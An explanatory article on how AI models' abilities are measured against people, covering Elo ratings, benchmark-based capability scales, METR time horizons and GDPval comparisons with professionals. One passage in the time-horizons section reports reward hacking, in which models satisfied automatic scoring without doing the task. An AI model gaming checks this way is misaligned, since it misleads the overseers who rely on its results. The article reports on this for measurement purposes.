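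Playing many games makes this ranking precise but does not show how the models compare with people. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* promised more than a hundred games between every pair of models. A thousand would measure the gaps between models more precisely but would not show whether the top model could beat a club player. To find that out, the models would have to play people, or programs whose strength against people is known. Saplin runs a chess test against a program that picks legal moves at random. The test can show whether a model plays sensibly at all, but it could not distinguish a club player from a grandmaster, because any competent player would win nearly every game.

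Illegal moves make a model's rating even harder to interpret. Saplin's test can give the model a list of legal moves to choose from, while the first Game Arena ratings came from games without such a list. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of making an illegal move on each turn, and one illegal move loses the game. It would get through 40 moves without an illegal one about 67% of the time (0.99^40), so even against a beginner its average score could not exceed 0.67. That score corresponds to a rating lead of about 120 points. If the beginner were rated 1,000, the model would be rated at most about 1,120.

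Suppose the same model plays a master rated 2,200 and wins half the games in which it makes no illegal move. It would score about 0.33 overall, for a rating of about 2,080. Its rating depends heavily on whom it plays, and neither rating would predict its results against the other opponent. A harness that rejects illegal moves would remove the problem, but it would also do part of the player's job.

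Tools would make an even bigger difference. If models could write and run code in chess, as they can in programming contests, a capable model could write a chess program and play its moves. That would test programming more than chess. The weak results in Game Arena come from models working out moves from text alone, which is close to how people have to play.

### When nobody can beat the model

Elo's lack of a maximum rating stops being an advantage once a model wins every game. Suppose a model beats the best person in a pool ten times in a row. At 95% confidence, its lead is at least about 180 points, because a smaller lead would give it less than a 5% chance of ten straight wins. But the results set no upper limit, since a lead of 5,000 points would fit them slightly better than a lead of 1,000.

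Points within a contest can help for a while. OpenAI's 8,300 points at AtCoder are more informative than first place alone, but a far stronger system that solved all five problems in ten minutes could have scored little more. Harder problems would separate the two systems, even if no person could solve them. Models can also keep playing each other, as chess programs do, and their ratings will continue to rise. Those ratings will measure how far one model is ahead of another, but they won't compare models with people.

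## Placing groups of people on an AI capability scale

Elo ratings can compare players who have never met, through the opponents they share. Capability scores work similarly, with benchmarks in place of opponents. Each score is a model's estimated position on a common scale, fitted to its results on many benchmarks. In 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added groups of people to such a scale as if they were models. It then estimated when models had passed average people and experts, and when they would pass the best.

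### The Rosetta Stone method

Benchmarks often saturate within a few years or even months, so models released far apart have seldom taken the same tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, worked around this by estimating the abilities of models and the difficulty of benchmarks together. The researchers, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, treat the score of model m on benchmark b as

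score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. When the two are equal, the expected score is 50%. The slope α_b controls how quickly scores rise with capability around that point. Models far above the benchmark's difficulty score close to 100% and models far below it score close to 0%, so a benchmark only separates models whose capability is fairly near its difficulty.

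Suppose model A has taken only an easy test, model B has taken only a hard one, and model X has taken both. Let both slopes be 1 and set the easy test's difficulty at 0. A scores 50% on the easy test, so its capability is 0. X scores 88%, which puts it at 2. On the hard test X scores 27%, which means the test is one unit above it, at 3. B scores 50% on the hard test, so B is at 3 as well. The formula can now fill in the two missing results, marked here with "predicted":

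| Model | Easy test (difficulty 0) | Hard test (difficulty 3) | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 5%, predicted | 0 |
| X | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| B | 95%, predicted | 50% | 3 |

In practice, researchers also have to estimate the slopes. If the hard test's slope were 0.5, the same 27% would put its difficulty at 4, and B would move up to 4 as well. A second model that had taken both tests would help researchers tell which slope is right. A model with a capability of 1 should score 12% on the hard test if the test's slope is 1, and 18% if it is 0.5.

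Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairings. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. As with Elo ratings, only differences have meaning, so they fixed the zero point and the unit using WinoGrande, a test of common sense. GPT-4 was estimated at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67).

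They think the method probably overestimates the difficulty of the hardest benchmarks. Few models do well on these, so most of the data come from the flat bottom of the curve. The method would then place a group of people tested mainly on these benchmarks too high on the scale.

Epoch AI now uses the method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which it updates as new results arrive. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and gives every other model a range of plausible values. It also shows that benchmarks of equal difficulty can have different slopes. The ARC-AGI and WeirdML benchmarks both have a difficulty of 145.4, but a model needs to gain about 13 index points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

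Epoch AI warns that an index value means nothing by itself. A model that scores 160 is more capable than one that scores 150, but neither score shows whether a person could do better.

### Entering people as models

In *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tries to add human reference points to an AI capability scale. The lab collected published human scores on the benchmarks used to test models, sorted the people into groups, and estimated each group's capability as it would a model's. The main analysis covers technical and scientific tests.

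| Group | Who they are | Capability | Main scores behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | Crowd workers and other non-specialists | 0.55 | MMLU 34.5%, ScienceQA 88.4% |
| Skilled generalist | People with advanced education in another field | 1.54 | GPQA Diamond 21.9%, GSM8K 96.8%, MATH 40%, OSWorld 72.4% |
| Domain expert | PhD-level specialists and professionals | 2.54 | GPQA Diamond 81.2% and 69.7%, MMLU 89.8% |
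| Committee of domain experts | Experts' pooled results | 2.97 | FrontierMath 35%, PRBench Finance 79.6% |
| Top performer | Elite performers | 4.53 | MATH 90%, GeoBench 90% |

GPT-5 scores 2.81 on this scale, between a domain expert and a committee of domain experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro matches the domain expert, and Claude 3 Opus is just above the skilled generalist. GPT-5's score differs from the 2.65 in the original paper because the lab used a different set of benchmarks and moved the zero point.

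The lab then drew a straight line through the scores of the top three models over time. The line crosses the average human in December 2022, the skilled generalist in February 2024 and the domain expert in May 2025. It reaches the top performer around October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028. The interval does not account for error in the top performer's position.

One reader of the lab's post objected that average people and experts are still employable. The lab replied that its claim covers only accuracy on closed-ended test questions, and that real work involves ambiguity and judgment that benchmarks leave out. Epoch AI's own experience supports this caution. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met Epoch AI's standard for employees, not even the two at the top of its index.

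### The projection against newer scores

Newer index values fit the projected pace fairly well, although comparing them requires a rough conversion. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-5 are about 1.27 units apart on the lab's scale and 23.5 points apart in Epoch AI's published table, so one unit equals roughly 18.5 points. That would put a top performer at about 182 on the index. Using Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Claude 3 Opus gives about 177, 184 or 194, depending on which of three Gemini versions the lab meant.

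GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scores 166 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Epoch AI finds that the best scores have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, models would gain the remaining 16 points and reach 182 in about November 2027. The other conversions give dates between mid-2027 and September 2028.

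The rate of improvement could change again. Epoch AI reports that the top score grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two years before that. But the placement of people on the scale is more uncertain than the trend in model scores. The newer results show that models are still improving at about the expected rate, but they can't show whether top performers belong at 4.53.

### How much the human positions rest on

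The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab acknowledges that most groups have only two to four scores. The "top performer" is a composite of two people. One is a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, who got 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems. The other is the top player on GeoBench, a test of working out where a photograph was taken.

A score near the maximum also gives an imprecise estimate of ability on a logistic curve. On a test with a slope of 1, a score of 90% places the test-taker 2.2 units above the test's difficulty, and 95% places them 2.9 units above. If MATH were the only test and had that slope, a few more correct answers from the medallist would have delayed the projected crossing by about 11 months.

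The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab entered the MATH scores under level 5, the hardest level, but the people answered questions from all levels, according to the source notes in the version of its post that names them. They would probably have scored lower on level 5 alone, so the scale may overrate both the medallist and the computer science student whose 40% counts towards the skilled generalist's score.

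On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, 40 strong undergraduates and specialists worked in teams for four and a half hours with internet access. The committee's score of 35% is the share of problems solved by at least one team. Its 79.6% for PRBench Finance is the rate at which experts agreed with each other, not a score for doing the tasks. These scores therefore do not measure what a committee would achieve on an ordinary exam. Models have since scored far above 35% on FrontierMath. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives Claude Fable 5 87% on the benchmark's first three tiers, although these may not be the same questions that the teams attempted.

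Two of the three scores for domain experts come from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in biology, physics and chemistry. The third is an estimate for MMLU by that benchmark's creators. On GPQA Diamond, the experts who checked the questions for its creators scored 81.2%, while PhD-level experts recruited by OpenAI scored 69.7%. At a slope of 1, that difference equals 0.63 units on the capability scale, more than half the distance between the skilled generalist and the domain expert.

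The way the creators chose the questions may explain part of the difference. They built the Diamond set from questions that experts generally got right and most non-experts got wrong, then reported scores from the same people's answers. This raised the experts' score and lowered the non-experts' score. The non-experts scored 21.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. OpenAI's experts played no part in the selection, so their 70% is probably the better estimate of how a new group of specialists would do.

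GPQA's "non-experts" also had or were pursuing PhDs, but in other fields. A chemist is a domain expert on the chemistry questions and a skilled generalist on the physics ones, so the same person can be in two groups that are one unit apart on the scale. The comparison is easier on people than on models in one respect, because each question goes to a specialist in its subject, while a model has to answer all of them. A model that matches the experts' overall score has therefore done something that no individual expert did.

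### The eight removed benchmarks

The lab removed eight of the 38 benchmarks before its main analysis: ARC-AGI, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, PIQA, SimpleBench, TriviaQA, VPCT and WinoGrande. It describes these eight as easy for people and says they have been hard for models. When the lab restored them, the average human ranked above both the skilled generalist and the domain expert. Although the lab removed TriviaQA, its table of human scores still lists a TriviaQA result for the average human.

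This happens because the method infers a benchmark's difficulty from who fails it, and nearly all the test-takers are models. On VPCT, a test of visual physics, three volunteers answered everything correctly. If models struggle with the same questions, the formula rates the test as very difficult and the volunteers as very capable. Researchers had mostly tested the better-educated groups on hard scientific exams, so those groups got no such boost.

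The lab tried to fill the gaps by assuming that skilled generalists and experts would score 100% wherever average people scored above 90%. This moved most of the expert groups back above the average human, but the average human's score stayed too high. The lab attributes this to the lack of results for ordinary people on hard tests.

More human data could correct the order of the human groups, but it would not correct their comparison with models. If every benchmark's slope is positive, the test-taker with the higher capability has the higher expected score on every benchmark. An average person who scores 34.5% on MMLU and 100% on VPCT will score below many models on MMLU and above the same models on VPCT, and a single capability number cannot represent both results.

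A single capability scale fits people better than models because people who can do harder tasks are more likely to be able to do easier ones too. Someone who can solve a doctoral-level chemistry problem can almost certainly predict where a ball will roll. Models' abilities are often uneven, so a model's success on the chemistry problem is much weaker evidence that it can make that prediction.

Removing the eight tests gave the lab a consistent scale but narrowed the set of tasks. Its claim that models passed the average human in December 2022 may well be right for technical and scientific exams. But it is not evidence that they had done so across cognitive work in general, because the lab had removed many of the tests on which people did better than models.

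### Scales with several dimensions

The natural remedy is to give each test-taker several abilities and let each benchmark draw on them in different proportions. With two abilities, the formula becomes

score(m, b) = σ(α_b1 C_m1 + α_b2 C_m2 − d_b)

where C_m1 and C_m2 are the model's two abilities, α_b1 and α_b2 are how much the benchmark depends on each, and d_b sets its overall difficulty. Suppose a person has 2 for everyday physical reasoning and −1 for science, and a model has 0 and 2. On a test that depends only on physical reasoning, with d_b = 0, the person is expected to score 88% and the model 50%. On a similar test of science, the person's expected score is 27% and the model's is 88%. Both results now fit without any need to remove a test.

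Even models differ from one another in this way. Ho and colleagues cite Greg Burnham's analysis of nearly the same data, in which two components explained most of the variation in benchmark scores. The first was close to general capability. Burnham called the second "Claudiness" because it combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, a pattern common in Claude models.

Epoch AI also publishes separate indexes for some subjects. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 167. The six points between Astra's two scores equal about five months of progress at the recent rate. Epoch AI says that a specialised model may get a low general score despite being very capable in its own field.

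ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), which Lexin Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2025, starts by rating the test questions instead of starting from the scores. A language model follows written guidelines to rate each question, from 0 to 5 or higher, on 18 kinds of demand, such as attention, logical reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences. A tested model's ability on each scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, so each model gets a profile of scores.

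ADeLe avoids the problem with VPCT because it rates a question from a description of what the question requires, not from how many models failed it. A puzzle can be easy by ADeLe's guidelines even if most models fail it. However, the ratings depend on the guidelines and on the language model that applies them, and they don't by themselves show what level a typical person reaches. Romero and colleagues propose rating questions by the share of the world's population that could answer them, which would allow that comparison with people if researchers had the data.

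Every added dimension also makes the lack of data worse. Two scores for a group are not enough to estimate two separate abilities, let alone 18, unless researchers make strong assumptions about how the abilities are related. For people, the most useful next step would be to give the same group a wide range of tests, including exams too hard for most of them and puzzles that experts would find trivial.

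### When the tests are wrong

Any scale built from benchmarks also inherits their mistakes. For the Yale-led study *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun et al., 2026), faculty members and graduate researchers checked six physics benchmarks in their own subfields. For each answer marked wrong, they decided whether the model had made a mistake, the grader had rejected a correct answer, or the question or reference solution was faulty. In 250 such answers, they found only 12 genuine physics errors by the model, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*.

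The scores of GPT-5.6 Sol rose on all six benchmarks after the corrections:

| Benchmark | Questions before | Questions after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 | 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70 | 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

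These increases have different causes. The HLE-Physics percentage rose because the test got shorter, with the model going from about 96 correct answers out of 202 (47.3%) to about 91 out of 116 (78.7%). CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory, is better evidence that faulty materials had understated the model's ability, because the experts kept 49 of its 50 questions and repaired 29 of them. On CritPt, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 questions the experts checked, even before they repaired any wording. Most of the rise there came from marking the answers against solutions the experts had worked out themselves, because they did not have the official ones.

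The 12 in 250 also understates how often the model gets physics wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol still failed about a fifth of its attempts on the remaining HLE-Physics questions. For four of the six benchmarks, the experts checked only questions that the model had failed on every attempt, so they did not count occasional mistakes on sound questions. They also classed every case with a faulty question as a benchmark error, even if the model's reasoning was also poor.

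Errors like these can change models' rankings as well as their scores. On PHYBench, GPT-5.6 Sol originally came last of three, behind Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. After the corrections it came first, though all three were within three points of each other. The automatic grader had rejected correct answers written in an unexpected form. In one case it gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference solution was (√6/18)P, which is the same quantity. An index built on the original scores would have understated the capability of models whose correct answers were rejected.

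Faulty questions also make strong models appear closer in ability than they are. On a sound test with a slope of 1, models that answer 90% and 98% of questions correctly are about 1.7 units apart on the scale. If a quarter of the reference answers are wrong, the two models score about 68% and 74%, and the gap shrinks to 0.3. The test also looks far from saturated, although it can measure almost no further improvement. Faulty questions can misplace people on the scale too, particularly if a human grader marks their answers and an automatic grader marks the models'.

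Having experts check every question is expensive, since MMLU alone has about 14,000. Stanford Data Science (2025) describes statistics that flag suspicious questions for experts to review. Across nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the flagged questions turned out to be flawed. The statistics assume that a test measures a single ability, so a question looks suspicious if strong models fail it and weaker ones pass. But a good question could produce the same pattern if the models' abilities are uneven.

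## Time horizons: rating models by how long people take

Capability scores use units that have no meaning outside their own scale. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, instead rates models in minutes and hours of human work. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes successfully 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant for real work.

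### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR first times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus describes one of the longer tasks, writing code that spots duplicate payments arriving from different time zones and in different currencies. Its instructions run to 3,000 words. A model then attempts each task six times, using a harness that gives it tools, and METR scores the results automatically.

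The last step is to fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success, P, to the human time, t:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, the value of t at which P is one half, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve is a logistic function of log t, so the odds of success are (h/t)^β to 1.

Suppose a model makes nine attempts at each of four tasks:

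| Invented task | Skilled person's time | Successes out of nine | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a date that displays wrongly | 15 minutes | 8 | 8 to 1 |
| Add a search box to a website | 1 hour | 6 | 2 to 1 |
| Speed up a slow database | 4 hours | 3 | 1 to 2 |
| Build a booking system | 16 hours | 1 | 1 to 8 |

The model's odds of success fall to a quarter each time the task gets four times as long, so β is 1. The odds are even at 2 hours, so that is the 50% horizon. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, which the model reaches only on tasks a quarter as long, so its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. A 99% chance means odds of 99 to 1, so its 99% horizon is 73 seconds.

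METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the general formula, in which a model succeeds with probability p on tasks of length h(1/p − 1)^(1/β). If β were 0.5, success would fall more slowly with length, and the 80% horizon in the example would be only 7.5 minutes. Real models can fall between these two cases. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizons at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those estimates imply a β of about 0.6.

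METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

Succeeding "half the time" could mean always solving half the tasks or solving every task on half the attempts. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

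### The people behind the times

METR pays professionals to do the tasks. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. According to emptysqua.re's review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, they earned extra pay for speed or success. Some failed because they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours.

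METR leaves these failures out and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people finish in 2 hours and 8 hours and two others give up, the task counts as 4 hours long. People who fail would probably have needed longer than those who succeed, so leaving them out makes hard tasks look shorter than they are and lowers the models' horizons.

Unfamiliarity with the work has the opposite effect. Contractors start out knowing little about the project, so METR thinks its figures probably overestimate how long an expert would need. Naam estimates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that an expert in the particular field can be up to ten times faster than a generally skilled programmer. At that ratio, a task that METR rates at ten hours would take the expert one hour.

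METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a set of 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin criticises METR's sample of people as very small and biased towards the researchers' own peers.

Because failed human attempts are dropped, the horizon compares a model's success rate with people's speed and ignores how often people succeed. An alternative is to find the task length at which a model's success rate drops below people's. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* does this for Claude Opus 4.5, and its figure is equal to more than 800,000 years. If better-motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the result would be 35.9 minutes. The result changes this much because the two success curves are nearly parallel, so a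 slight tilt in either one moves their crossing point a long way. METR's human data therefore cannot yet show where models stop matching skilled people on these tasks.

### Growth since 2019

Kwa and colleagues found in 2025 that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It had grown from two seconds for GPT-2 to nearly two hours for OpenAI's o3. METR re-estimated some of these horizons in January 2026, when it enlarged the task set from 170 to 228:

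| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The figures for Opus 4.6 come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, by the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026). They date from after METR corrected its curve-fitting in March, so they are not exactly comparable with the other rows.

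The choice of tasks affects the trend as well as individual scores. On the enlarged task set, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and a later version of GPT-4's fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days (interval 129 to 211) to 131 days (107 to 161), though the models were mostly the same. METR thinks the added tasks came from a slightly different range of difficulty. For models since 2024 only, the doubling time was 89 days.

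### Measuring the newest models

METR can estimate a model's horizon precisely only if its task set includes tasks the model usually fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks available, so the interval around its estimated horizon extends to 66 hours. David Rein of METR wrote of that estimate, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable with its existing tasks.

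In November, METR released a new version of its task set, with tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than any in the original. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the results, and its full title adds that those capabilities are "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

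These figures roughly agree with the earlier ones. If the horizon was 12 hours in February and doubled every 3.6 months, it would have reached about 46 hours in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Doubling every seven months would have given only 24 hours. But if the interval around a 40-hour estimate is proportionally as wide as the one for Opus 4.6, the horizon could be anywhere between 17 and 220 hours. The added tasks should help narrow that range, but less so if most of their lengths are estimates, as the lengths of the longest tasks were in January.

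The 80% horizon may be the better guide to current models, because it falls among shorter tasks that people have actually done. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's risk report of May 2026 gave the best public models an 80% horizon of about 1.5 hours (interval 50 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes) and a 50% horizon of about 12 hours (interval 5 to 61 hours). The upper bound is roughly three times the lower bound for the 80% horizon and twelve times for the 50% horizon.

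Some runs score as successes because the model found a way to satisfy the automatic scoring without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR looks for this with software and human reviewers. According to Metavert, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

### What a ten-hour horizon does not mean

A ten-hour horizon means that a model succeeds half the time on test tasks that would take a person ten hours. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would, so the horizon isn't the time a model can work alone, though people often read it that way. People also often take it to mean that a model can do any ten hours of human work, but the tasks are a narrow selection of what people do in that time, and the model fails half of those it is given at that length.

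METR compares its tasks to work for a new employee or a freelancer, because the instructions contain everything needed to do them. An established employee also draws on past conversations and unwritten knowledge of the project. An employer with a ten-hour job that depends on this background would have to explain much of it before the time horizon applied.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a version of the method to other fields, including self-driving and using ordinary computer programs, though with less reliable data. It found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. For example, a model with a ten-hour horizon in one field could have a horizon a thousand times shorter, or 36 seconds, in another.

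### Untidy work

Even within software, METR's tasks are less messy than most jobs. They have clear goals and involve no other people, and few of them have limited resources or penalties for mistakes. Kwa and colleagues rated how messy each task was, meaning how many of the complications of real work it had. Witkin points out that no model had a success rate above 30% on the messier half of the tasks that take people a minute or longer, and he would treat this as the main result. Those models date from early 2025 or before, so the figure doesn't show what current models can do, but it does show that length is only part of what makes a task difficult for a model.

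The November update included tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Judging this work is much harder than checking whether a program runs, so the ratings depend partly on the judges' taste.

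Automatic tests can also pass code that isn't good enough to use. On SWE-bench, a benchmark built from problems in real open-source projects, maintainers of such projects rejected half of the AI solutions that had passed the tests. *AI time horizons double every seven months, METR study shows* (2026) attributes the rejections to poor code quality and departures from a project's conventions. If maintainers rejected half of the passing solutions at every task length, a model's success rate could never exceed 50% by their standard, even on one-minute fixes. They would presumably reject some human-written code too, so a fair comparison would have them judge both without knowing which was which.

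### Real tasks at OpenAI and Google

AI companies have begun to publish success rates on their own work. At OpenAI, success on research tasks that would take a person an estimated two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). On tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. Drawing METR's curve through these results, with 3 and 6 hours as the typical lengths, gives approximate horizons:

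| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 54 minutes | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

Each curve is based on only two points, and the 80% horizons lie far outside the range of the data. Still, Naam gets a similar 80% horizon of 16 minutes for OpenAI after allowing for ambiguous or impossible requests. The figure for Google is about nine minutes.

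By this rough calculation, the 50% horizon at OpenAI doubled in about five months, while the 80% horizon hardly grew. On METR's tasks, the two horizons have grown at very similar rates. If the difference is real, models are succeeding more often on long research tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

Naam calculates that forecasts based on METR's scale overstate the 80% horizon by a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. But those forecasts are extrapolated from Epoch AI's capability index, and the gap with METR's own measurements is smaller. Naam puts Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon on METR's tasks at 4 hours, which is 15 times OpenAI's figure of 16 minutes. Much of that difference could come from how people's time is counted, if OpenAI's estimates assume staff who know the code and METR's contractors are up to ten times slower. The rest could come from messier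 tasks or errors in OpenAI's estimates.

Agents' success depends on the kind of work as well as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

### Whether a long enough horizon would be human-level work

The best argument that a model with a month-long horizon could do much of people's work comes from how METR defines a task. Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a manager could easily divide it among a thousand people. In a long task, each step must depend on earlier ones, as in debugging a complex system. A model with a month-long horizon could complete a month of such connected work about half the time, and many jobs consist largely of such work.

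Marcus replies in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low bar and that reliability has always been the main problem with these models. The objection matters most when every task in a project must succeed, because the chance of failure grows with each added task, as it does with each token of a long exact-match answer. It is weaker when someone can easily spot a failure and rerun the task, as programmers often can.

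In the earlier article, Marcus and Ernest Davis also object to using human time to measure difficulty. A person needs far longer to multiply two ten-digit numbers than to follow a joke, but the multiplication is trivial for a computer. Human time can still be a useful measure if it predicts which tasks models fail. It does so fairly well within software, but there is much less reason to expect it to do so across different kinds of work. A model with a 16-hour horizon in software might not be able to watch a new two-hour film and discuss the plot sensibly, to use Marcus's example.

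A month-long horizon on METR's tasks would therefore be strong evidence that models can replace a capable freelancer on well-specified software projects where failures do little harm. Other kinds of work would need their own horizon measurements, at a success rate an employer would accept.

Extrapolating the trend is a separate problem. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argues that readers were wrong to take the 2025 results as confirmation that AGI was five years away, because the results provided little evidence about AGI except against the most aggressive forecasts. METR fits an exponential curve because it matched the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and because growth has shown no sign of slowing. But METR notes that the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so a good fit cannot show when growth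 will level off.

Growth in time horizons may slow. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* attributes some of the recent pace to rapidly growing spending on reinforcement learning, and predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once that training takes up a sizeable share of developers' computation. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as it can on most of METR's tasks, so horizons on those tasks may grow faster than on work that is hard to score.

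So far, though, extrapolation has underestimated progress. Ajeya Cotra writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that she had forecast a 50% horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. Extending the older trend alone would have given a little under 20 hours. GPT-6 Astra reached a horizon of about a working week with three months of the year left.

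## Professionals and models on the same work

A time horizon uses people only to measure how long a task is, so it doesn't show whether they would have done the work better than the model. Several recent studies compare the work itself, and their results for a single model can differ widely. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, according to ZDNet Korea's *오픈AI, GPT-5.5 출시…앤트로픽과 정면 비교 승부*. It passed 24.0% of the tasks in *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the University of California, Berkeley. On the Remote Labor Index, a set of online freelance projects, it scored 6.3%, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026).

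All three tests require finished professional work. The projects differ, and the Remote Labor Index includes a lot of architecture, animation and 3D design. But much of the gap between the tests' results comes from how precisely the task is specified, which people the model has to match and how graders judge the result. The verdict can also depend on whether cost and speed count.

### Judging finished work blind

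For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited professionals from 44 occupations, with 14 years of experience on average. The professionals turned their own work into tasks, each with a request, usually some reference files, and a finished product such as a legal brief or a care plan. The 220 tasks that OpenAI released take a professional about seven hours on average. Other experts in the same occupation then ranked the unlabeled human and model products, usually spending more than an hour on each comparison.

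In 2025, graders judged Claude Opus 4.1's work at least as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons, the highest share for any model. This was close to parity but short of it, since parity is above 50% when ties count toward the share. For example, if 10% of comparisons were ties, a model as good as the professionals would win 45% and lose 45%, for a score of 55%.

By April 2026, OpenAI was reporting scores on GDPval of 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. If these are also shares of wins and ties, graders preferred the professional's work in fewer than a fifth of comparisons with either model. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor on GDPval v2, an internal follow-up with longer assignments. That gain doesn't show how either model compares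 with a professional.

The blind judging is less reliable than it sounds. Experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time, and some could probably guess which product came from a model, since Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won 48% of comparisons on PowerPoint files but only 14% on plain text, and suggests that neat layout swayed the graders. The plain-text tasks also came from different kinds of jobs, so layout may not fully explain the gap. Still, someone comparing two large spreadsheets could easily notice which is tidier and miss a wrong figure.

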